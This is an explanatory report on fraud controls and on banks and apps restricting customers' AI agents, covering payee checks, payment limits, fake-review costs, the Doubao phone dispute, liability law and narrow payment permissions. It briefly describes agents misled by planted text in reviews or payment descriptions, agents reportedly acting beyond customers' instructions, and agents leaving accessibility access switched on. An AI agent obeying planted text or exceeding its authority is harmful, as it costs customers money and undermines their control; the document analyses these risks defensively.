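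Much fraud can remain after banks improve their identity checks. In Malaysia, scam losses reached a record RM2.8 billion in 2025, the year after unauthorised transactions fell, and victims had authorised the payment in 95% of online fraud cases (The Vibes' *Most online fraud losses in Malaysia driven by victims’ own transactions* (2026)). In Europe, the benefit of strong authentication was less clear for bank transfers than for cards. The European Banking Authority says customers bore about 85% of transfer fraud losses in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into paying.

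An assistant misled by planted text creates the same problem if its owner approves the payment without noticing.

### Checking the payee's name

Before a transfer, the sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank whether the name the customer typed matches the account. The customer then sees a match, a close match or a warning. More than 300 British firms use this check, and it covers over 99% of transactions on the two main transfer systems, according to *Thought piece from Kate Fitzgerald*, a note from the UK's payments regulator.

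The check helps when the customer means to pay one person and a criminal substitutes another account. For example, a home buyer may receive a fake email with new bank details for their solicitor. UK Finance calls this "malicious redirection", and it accounted for over half of British scam losses in 2020 but just under a quarter in 2025.

A name check does little against a "malicious payee", somebody the victim knowingly pays for goods that never arrive or an investment that doesn't exist. The name matches because the scammer gave the victim the name on the account. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. The contrast is consistent with name checks working, though banks also changed their warnings and monitoring over the same years. Vixio describes an early review by the UK regulator, which concluded that name checks helped but would not be enough on their own.

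Nor does a warning protect an account that a criminal already controls. The criminal sees the warning and continues.

Much of Europe introduced similar checks in October 2025, and 2,768 payment firms had joined the main scheme by April 2026, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC update on payment schemes and VOP deployment* (2026). In early results from Luxembourg, 60% of checks gave a full match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, according to *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* by ABBL, the country's bankers' association. Fraud makes up only about 0.002% of the value of European payments, so nearly all of those mismatches must be innocent, perhaps caused by a nickname or a company's trading name. People who see many false warnings may stop reading them.

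Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, counted 57.4 million verifications in its service's first five months, but that figure doesn't measure how much fraud the service prevented. A payments specialist quoted by nocash.ro about three months after the European launch said it was too early to assess any reduction in fraud.

### Limits and delays

A daily limit caps what a fraudster can take before somebody intervenes:

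*maximum loss = L × d*

Here *L* is the daily limit and *d* is the number of days on which payments continue. With a hypothetical limit of £1,000, an owner who notices a takeover after two days loses at most £2,000. A romance scam victim who keeps paying for 60 days could lose £60,000 without exceeding the limit.

UK Finance's counts of payments and cases give an average of about 1.5 payments per purchase scam, 3.8 per investment scam and 9.7 per romance scam. A limit on the size of each payment is therefore weak protection against romance fraud, but the bank has many more chances to interrupt it.

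Singapore's police and their partner banks sent over 32,800 text alerts to more than 26,000 scam victims in 2025, urging them to stop further transfers, according to Police Life's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). Community officers also stopped 1,266 people whom financial institutions had referred because of suspicious transfers. The police estimate that such interventions avoided at least S$348 million in losses, though nobody can know how much the victims would otherwise have sent.

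The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that scam cases fell by 27.6% that year and losses by 17.9%, to about S$913 million. Excluding one S$125 million cryptocurrency theft in 2024, losses fell by only about 7.5%. The drop in cases is better evidence of progress, but it can't be credited to alerts alone.

Delaying a transfer similarly gives the bank time to phone the customer, and gives the customer time away from the scammer's pressure. Delays also hold up legitimate house purchases and emergency payments, so banks try to reserve them for transfers that look risky.

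### Watching the account that receives the money

Stolen money has to arrive in an account, whether a person or an agent made the payment. Criminals often use "mule" accounts, whose holders receive stolen money and pass it on, sometimes without realising they are part of a fraud. The receiving bank may notice that a little-used account has started taking money from strangers and sending it on within minutes, and can then hold the funds. Some innocent accounts look similar, such as one collecting donations for a funeral.

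Until October 2024, British banks had limited financial reason to look for mules, because the victim's bank usually handled the claim. The regulator then began requiring banks to reimburse eligible scam victims up to £85,000, with the receiving bank paying half. The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to assess the change. APP stands for "authorised push payment", a transfer the customer makes.

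The evaluators used data from 23 payment firms to compare the first year of the policy with April to December 2023. The monthly value of scams within their definition was about 21% lower under the policy, equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from around 39,600 to 34,700 a month, although small-value scams increased again in mid-2025.

The five firms that had received scam money at the highest rates, relative to their size, cut those rates by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't improve. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the new liability worked, because the firms with the most to lose improved most. That is plausible, and firms said the same in interviews. But firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve somewhat anyway, and there was no comparison group because the rule applied to every firm at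 once.

UK Finance reported a 19% rise in scam losses for 2025, which seems to contradict the evaluation, mainly because of timing. UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happened and includes only scams reported within six months. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so the evaluation can't yet show whether the policy reduced those scams.

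Some fraud may also have moved to payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. Scam losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The increase is about half the measured domestic fall, though the two figures use different dates and other causes may have contributed.

Even with these incentives, the sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. Reimbursement helps the victim, but the criminal usually keeps the money unless a bank stops it in time.

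### Making a fake review cost more

A review site can't follow stolen money, but it can make each review more expensive to produce. The cost of one fake review is roughly

*C = v / r + p*

where *v* is the cost of a verified account, *r* is the number of reviews it posts before the site removes it, and *p* is the cost of any purchase the site requires.

Fraudsters can buy the confirmation codes that platforms text to new users. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in Science, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reports prices from 8 cents. At that price, even if the site removes an account after one review, the code adds only 8 cents to the cost of that review. Running a hosted model for one phone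 task in the Fudan tests cost between 1 and 22 cents, so neither the code nor the agent's labour is much of a barrier. Code prices vary by country and platform, and police action against suppliers could raise them.

**Proof of purchase** can raise the cost of a fake review much further. Suppose a marketplace accepts reviews only from buyers, and the product costs $20. A competitor has to spend $20 to post a bad review, unless they can return the product. A seller who buys their own product to praise it gets most of the price back. After a 15% marketplace commission, the fake review costs them $3 plus delivery, still nearly 40 times the price of the cheapest phone check. The rule therefore protects businesses from rivals better than it protects shoppers from dishonest sellers. It is also hard to apply to restaurants where people pay in cash, and it doesn't stop sellers from paying real customers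 for praise.

**Limits on new accounts** reduce *r*. A site can restrict how often a new account posts, or give its ratings less weight until it has some history. Fraudsters then need more accounts or more time, but an honest newcomer with a complaint also has less influence at first.

When a site finds a coordinated group by comparing accounts, it can remove all of the group's reviews together. The group then loses what it invested in every account, including those that had looked harmless. Mistakes are also more serious, because one may delete dozens of honest reviews of a small business. The case for these measures is based more on costs and incentives than on measured results.

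### The American rule on fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can also punish businesses that buy fake reviews. The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) summarises the FTC's rule, in force since October 2024. Businesses may not write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. They may not pay for reviews on condition that the reviews are positive or negative, and company insiders who write reviews generally have to disclose their connection. The rule also covers misleading review websites, suppressing bad reviews, and fake followers, likes and views.

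A review by an invented customer is fake whether a person, a script or an agent posted it, so the agency doesn't have to prove that anyone used AI. The six prohibited practices don't include mass complaints that get a rival's account suspended.

The FTC was slow to enforce the rule. Its first public action came on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the letters followed consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves. One concern was that employees had been paid for soliciting five-star reviews from friends and family.

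In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed for children's growth. It alleged that they rewarded customers for five-star reviews, had employees post fake ones, and created fake social media profiles. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had invented local repair businesses and posted five-star reviews for them. Checking for proof of purchase might have exposed some of these reviews, but not those by TruHeight's real customers.

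The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a fake review earned a business $100, a 0.19% chance of paying that penalty would cancel the expected gain. But the penalty can deter only businesses that the authorities can identify and collect from, so an anonymous seller abroad has little to fear.

### The four frauds and the main controls

The ratings below assume that the control works as intended. "Raises cost" includes controls that reduce what the fraudster can take.

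| Control | Scams | Fake reviews and traffic | Account takeover | Payment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkeys and bound devices | Does little: the real customer pays | Does little: fraudsters own the accounts | Stops most stolen-code logins, but not malware on the bound phone | Raises cost: card details alone may not be enough |
| Step-up checks and waiting periods | Does little: the victim cooperates | Does little: fraudsters can approve their own requests | Raises cost: the owner has time to object | Raises cost, but malware may obtain the approval |
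| Payee-name checks | Raises cost of redirection; does little if the victim trusts the payee | Does little: there is no transfer to check | Does little: the thief is already inside | Does little: the thief ignores the warning |
| Payment limits and delays | Raises cost, less so in long scams | Does little: few large payments are involved | Raises cost: less money is within reach | Raises cost: caps losses before discovery |
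| Monitoring of receiving accounts | Raises cost: mule accounts need replacing | Does little: there is no stolen money to trace | Raises cost if the aim is a transfer | Raises cost of transfers; does little about goods bought by card |
| Proof of purchase | Does little: no review is needed | Raises cost of reviews, especially attacks on rivals; does little about likes and views | Does little: the account may have real purchases | Does little: the thief wants money or goods |
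| Phone checks and new-account limits | Raises cost slightly: numbers are cheap | Raises cost slightly: more accounts are needed | Does little: the account is already established | Does little on a victim's account |
| Removal of coordinated groups | Raises cost when scam accounts are linked | Raises cost: many accounts are lost together | Does little: one login may be enough | Does little: one payment may be enough |

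## Should apps shut out customers' own agents?

Banks have good reason to refuse an agent that logs in with a customer's password and can then move any amount of money. The case for banning all agents from all apps is much weaker, because fraudsters can hide their agents and a ban would mainly affect customers who use them openly. Large apps in China and large banks in the United States have restricted agents anyway, apparently as a precaution.

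### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025 the Chinese phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a phone with a built-in agent from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It cost 3,499 yuan (about $495), and at first only developers and people in the industry could get one. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) describes an official demonstration in which the agent, Doubao Phone Assistant, compared prices across rival shopping apps and booked restaurants.

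Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) explain in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* that ByteDance's assistant held a permission that phone makers usually reserve for their own system software. It could read the screen and imitate the user's touches. As with Google's Android Computer Control, the makers of the other apps didn't have to agree to this.

Within three days, users were reporting problems. WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, displayed a message about an abnormal "login environment" and logged them out. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to turn off the assistant before continuing. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked the phone (Sacks, 2026, *China's Agentic AI Controversy*).

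WeChat, which Tencent owns, said it had not deliberately acted against the assistant and suggested that its security controls may have reacted automatically. That is plausible, since such controls are meant to detect software that imitates touches. But Tencent could presumably have adjusted them to let the assistant in. Sacks also reports that, a few weeks earlier, WeChat users had suspected Tencent of stopping a Huawei agent from starting calls.

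ByteDance's team denied any malicious hacking. It said the assistant used its special permission only with the user's explicit consent, would not make payments or pass identity checks for the user, and did not store screen content in the cloud. On 5 December, ByteDance announced new limits. According to China Daily, it restricted the automatic collection of points and rewards, further limited the assistant in banking and payment apps, and suspended it in some competitive games. ByteDance also asked for clear rules instead of a blanket refusal of users' right to use AI.

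Only some of the limits that apps place on agents concern fraud. Limits in financial apps reduce how much money a misled agent could lose. Limits on rewards protect apps that pay people for their attention, because one person with many phones could otherwise collect rewards for hundreds of accounts, much as a click farm does. Limits in games are meant to keep competition fair.

The most widely shared complaint was about privacy. Sacks describes a video in which a user found their bank balance visible on other devices signed in to Doubao. That could help a thief who got hold of one of those devices, but it is not itself theft. The apps began restricting the phone within days of its launch, so they were probably responding to what the agent could do rather than to actual fraud.

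### What American banks found

A similar dispute broke out in the West in autumn 2026. On 22 September, six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) published a report on AI shopping agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks said customers were enthusiastic but the technology was moving faster than consumer protections. They warned that agents might ask for card details and type them straight into websites, or steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection, though these warnings don't measure actual losses.

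Within a month, several large US firms had begun to shut agents out. The table combines three reports on them: Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026), PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), and Mills's *Scoop* (2026), an Axios article that relies largely on unnamed sources.

| Firm | Restriction | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
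| Citi | Outside agents may not log in or make transactions; some approved services may read account data | Albu |
| Bank of America | Limits agents while it works out who is liable; wants a person to approve money leaving an account | Albu |
| JPMorgan Chase | Keeps outside agents out until its own protective tools are ready | Albu |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks Muse, Meta's personal assistant, dozens of times a week | PYMNTS |
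| Morgan Stanley | Has begun to block outside agents | Mills |

Mills reports that banks had detected "unauthorized" agents in customers' accounts. Here, "unauthorized" usually means that the bank had not agreed to the agent's access, even though the customer had given it permission and a password. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that "a lot of cases" would simply be customers handing over their login details.

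Some banks had also seen agents phone call centres or take steps that seemed independent of the customer's instructions. This is more worrying, but the evidence is thin. Mills also reports that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so those banks would struggle to know whether an agent had acted on its own. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

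The Axios report is good evidence that customers were already letting agents into their accounts, and that banks found this hard to control. It describes no fraud and no customer who lost money. It also doesn't give the number of affected accounts or show how many agents worked through phone apps rather than websites.

### The banks' case

Sharing a password is a poor way to delegate a small task. A customer who wants an agent to check whether a bill has been paid has to give it a password that would also let it empty the account. The agent's maker may then store the password, and the bank can't withdraw the agent's access without also locking out the customer.

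Agents can also be misled, as the tests with planted text showed. If thousands of honest customers log in through agents on unfamiliar computers, a thief's login will look less unusual to the bank. JPMorgan Chase has talked of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Bank of America wants to avoid cases in which customers cannot trace money that an agent has moved.

These arguments are strong against giving an agent unlimited access by password, but much weaker against letting one compare headphone prices, where a mistake wastes a few minutes.

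### What customers lose

People want agents to do ordinary chores, such as keeping track of bills, filling in tedious forms and moving savings to better accounts. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, says that AI assistants could move spare cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5% a year. The average US current account pays 0.1%. A balance of $10,000 would therefore earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. A customer who never gets round to moving the money might gain more from a careful agent than they would expect to lose through its mistakes, though nobody has measured those expected losses.

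Without an agent, a disabled customer who can't see the screen well or control their hands precisely may have to give a relative or carer their phone and PIN, which is also risky and less private. Limiting agents to read-only access doesn't solve this, because the hard part may be making the payment. An app that bans agents therefore needs to give these customers another way to do the same things, and an exemption for screen readers won't cover everyone.

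Customers also have a legal argument for using their own agents. Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that an agent lawfully expresses the user's intent when it enters another company's app, provided it has the user's explicit authorisation and complies with the rules on personal data. Amazon sued the American AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's browser agent shopped for users in breach of Amazon's terms. Perplexity called Amazon a "bully" and similarly argued that people have a right to use AI tools of their choice.

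### Protecting customers or protecting business

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep agents out of their apps. A shopping app earns money when people browse, see adverts and notice products they weren't looking for. An agent sent to buy the cheapest kettle skips those adverts and products, or at least isn't swayed by them. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the Doubao phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Sacks writes that many developers hesitate to admit agents because doing so can reduce their data, traffic and advertising revenue.

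Banks have less advertising to protect, but they have cheap deposits. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in accounts that pay no interest. According to the Apollo report, paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined annual earnings. JPMorgan is also building its own cash-moving tool, Smart Cash, so it evidently doesn't object to automation itself.

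A bank can worry about both fraud and its deposits, and the same block serves both purposes, so none of this shows that the security concerns are a pretext. The alternative a company offers to outside agents is better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives. A bank that refuses shared passwords but gives outside agents a safe way to make small payments is acting as we would expect if fraud were its main concern. Fraud is a poor explanation for a shop blocking even price comparison by outside agents while its own assistant does the same job.

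A ban on customers' agents would also mainly affect only one of the three routes to fraud, the misled assistant. Malware on a victim's phone already operates without permission, and a fraudster with a thousand phones is already breaking the app's rules. Better detection might catch some of this fraud, but it would do so whether or not the app allowed honest agents.

### Agents that identify themselves

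Apps could instead let in agents that show who runs them. The six banks want to require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction. FStech's *Banks, bots and buying* describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, a framework for secure communication between shops and agents. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Visa and Mastercard released products for managing the risks of agents, and that they are working with the payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

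An app that can reliably identify agents can restrict them selectively. If one version of an assistant starts sending money to the wrong people, the bank can block that version and contact its maker while other agents keep working. The app can also set lower limits for agents than for people, or block agents from certain functions.

A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on their own phones can leave out the signature that identifies an agent and try to pass as a person. A disclosure requirement would therefore affect only people who obey it or whom the app can catch. A fraudster might also use a reputable company's agent, correctly identified, to post fake reviews from their own accounts.

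Identification can still help indirectly, by making undeclared automation more suspicious. Suppose that an app sees 10,000 sessions that software operates, of which 100 are fraudulent and none of those 100 declares itself. If no honest agent declares itself either, 1% of the undeclared sessions are fraudulent. If 90% of the honest ones do, the share becomes

*100 / (100 + 990) ≈ 9%*

and at 99% it reaches about half. The numbers are hypothetical, and the benefit depends on the app being able to recognise undeclared agents as software. It also requires apps to treat declared agents decently. If declaring itself gets an agent blocked, honest agents will have a reason to hide as well.

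### Permission for one task

A second approach limits what the agent may do. In place of a password, the customer gives it a narrow permission, such as "pay the supermarket up to £80 this week". The customer approves this once with a fingerprint, and the phone signs it with a cryptographic key. The agent then presents the signed permission with each payment. The bank checks the signature and accepts the payment only if

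*p ∈ P, a ≤ A, S + a ≤ B and t ≤ T*

Here *p* is the recipient and *P* the list of approved recipients, *a* is the amount and *A* the most allowed in one payment, *S* is the sum already spent and *B* the total budget, and *t* is the time and *T* the time the permission expires. If any condition fails, the bank refuses or asks the customer. Even if the agent misbehaves, under this permission it can't spend more than *B* or pay anyone who isn't on the list.

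The bank or card company, not the agent, has to enforce these limits. The permission should also end when the task is finished. Sacks describes a Chinese study of AI agents on six smartphones, in which some phones turned on accessibility access to order a ride and then left it on.

Companies are already building systems of this general kind. Google has released an Agent Payments Protocol with contributions from Mastercard, PayPal, Alipay and others, while Stripe and OpenAI have launched a separate standard, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. Shops may not want to support several systems, which is probably one reason the six banks ask for services that work together. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, calls for human authorisation and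 limits that others can verify cryptographically. His organisation develops authentication standards, so it has an interest in the outcome.

Narrow permissions work best for predictable payments. Someone who asks an agent to find the cheapest headphones doesn't know the seller in advance, so *P* has to be wide, and the agent could choose a fake shop that charges less than the limit. Asking for approval of each new seller would reduce this risk, but Wang Yuan, a Chinese data-law scholar whom Sacks quotes, warns that pop-up requests stop working when there are too many of them.

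Read-only access is the simplest limited permission, and most US banks allow it or are moving towards it. It prevents the agent from making payments, but a budgeting agent that leaks data could still reveal customers' balances, which the criminals behind RatHat wanted so that they could choose whom to rob.

### Functions instead of screens

Apps can also offer agents functions to call instead of controlling the screen, which Android already supports. A bank might offer "show the last ten payments" and "pay an existing recipient" but leave out "add a recipient" and "change the phone number". The agent never sees the rest of the app, and the bank knows that a request came through these functions rather than from a person tapping the screen.

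Some Chinese companies have started to open their services to agents. Alipay launched a portal that lets agents use services such as food delivery and finance, and the mapping app Gaode has adopted the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI systems to other software. Meituan, which sells tickets and takes restaurant bookings, did not support that protocol when Sacks wrote in March 2026.

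Functions are safer than screen control in most ways, but they don't remove the danger of planted text. A function that returns a shop's reviews or the description on a bank transfer can deliver a fraudster's words to the agent, just as a screen can.

Functions that an app provides for agents also let the app's maker decide what agents can do. The maker could, for example, leave out price comparison or reserve the best functions for its own assistant. Screen control lets an agent do whatever the customer could do by hand, which makes it both more useful and more dangerous. A sensible compromise would be to require agents to use the app's functions for payments and changes to security settings, but allow screen control for low-risk tasks such as searching and comparing. No published trial has measured how much fraud this would prevent or how many customers it would satisfy.

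### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms make customers responsible for what outside agents do in their accounts, including the agents' mistakes (Colliander, 2026, *Bankerna*). Bank of America has told customers that they could be responsible if they voluntarily give an agent access, subject to consumer protection law (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*).

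That last condition matters because payment law overrides a bank's terms in many places. The laws below all predate phone-interface agents and don't mention them, so the right-hand column is partly interpretation.

| | Payment that nobody with authority made | Wrong payment by an agent the customer let in |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Customer usually loses at most $50 after reporting quickly | Customer probably bears it if they shared their login |
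| European Union | Bank refunds; customer may bear up to €50, or more if grossly negligent | Depends on whether the customer consented to that payment |
| United Kingdom | Similar, with a limit of £35 | Same question; scam refunds may apply if someone deceived the customer |
| China | Payment provider bears it unless it proves the customer was at fault | Customer probably bears it |

In the United States, the federal rule on electronic transfers, Regulation E, treats a transfer as unauthorised if somebody else started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit. But if the customer gave that person the means of access, their transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. Beliūnas (2026) argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that this shifts liability to customers who share their passwords.

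The argument is reasonable but leaves gaps. The rule uses the word "person", and an AI agent isn't one, though the company that runs it might be. Under the official commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if a criminal obtained the means of access by fraud. But a criminal who plants text for an agent never obtains the login and only influences software that already has it. Customers can't sign away their rights under the law, so a bank's terms can settle only what the law leaves open. Albu reports that US officials think the law may need clarifying. In December, California was examining whether large banks were unfairly shifting such losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

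Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If a misled agent fills in the wrong recipient and the customer approves the payment with a fingerprint, the bank will say that the customer authorised it. If the agent pays without that approval, the bank normally has to refund the money first, though it may argue that sharing a password was gross negligence.

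Some agents could also work under existing European law, which lets licensed companies called payment initiation providers start payments for customers who explicitly consent. If a provider starts an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer and can recover the money from the provider if the provider was responsible. A customer whose agent worked through a licensed provider could therefore claim a refund without first having to establish which company's software had failed.

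The United Kingdom has kept similar rules, and its refunds for transfer scams are for people whom a criminal has deceived into paying. If the criminal deceived only the agent, and the customer never saw the payment, the case does not clearly count as either a scam or an unauthorised transfer. If the agent buys the wrong kettle by mistake, the case is neither, so the customer would have to rely on the shop's returns policy or a claim against the agent's maker.

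In **China**, the E-Commerce Law makes the payment provider bear losses from unauthorised payments unless it can prove that the customer was at fault. The same law binds parties to an online transaction to the contracts their automated systems make. Liu argues that an agent expresses its user's intent. If the agent's order therefore counts as the user's own, the user generally has to pay for it.

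Making customers bear every loss would be a mistake, because they can do the least to prevent it. Agent makers can make their products harder to mislead, and banks can enforce limits on amounts and recipients, but both have less reason to do so if someone else pays. Reimbursing customers for every loss would also be unwise, since some would give agents too much freedom. A fair rule might hold customers responsible for payments within a permission they knowingly gave, and make the bank or the agent's maker pay for anything outside it. An American Express executive told American Banker, "We're standing behind the agents," which suggests the company is willing to accept some responsibility.

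Any such rule needs evidence of what the customer allowed. The six banks have asked for a record of each purchase that covers what the customer requested, what they authorised, and what happened before and after payment (PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026)). An investigator could use this record to tell whether an agent exceeded its authority or the customer regrets the purchase. These records would also form a detailed history of what people buy and why, so somebody has to decide who may read them and for how long.

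### China's rules for phone agents

On the day the Doubao phone went on sale, a Chinese industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published guidelines on agent security. The guidelines bar agents from getting around an app's verification by imitating the user. The committee also favours "dual authorisation", which, as the name suggests, requires the app's permission as well as the user's, but it acknowledges that building a reliable system for this will take time.

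These guidelines were not law. When Sacks visited Beijing shortly after the launch, people in the industry told her that regulators were watching how the phone worked in practice before deciding whether to intervene. In March 2026 she described the contest over the coming rules and standards as still undecided.

Dual authorisation would largely settle the security dispute in the apps' favour, because it would let them refuse agents. A bank could refuse an agent it considered unsafe, but Taobao could also refuse one that sent shoppers to a cheaper rival. To prevent apps from refusing agents for commercial reasons, regulators could require them to give a security reason for each refusal and to admit any agent that meets a published standard.
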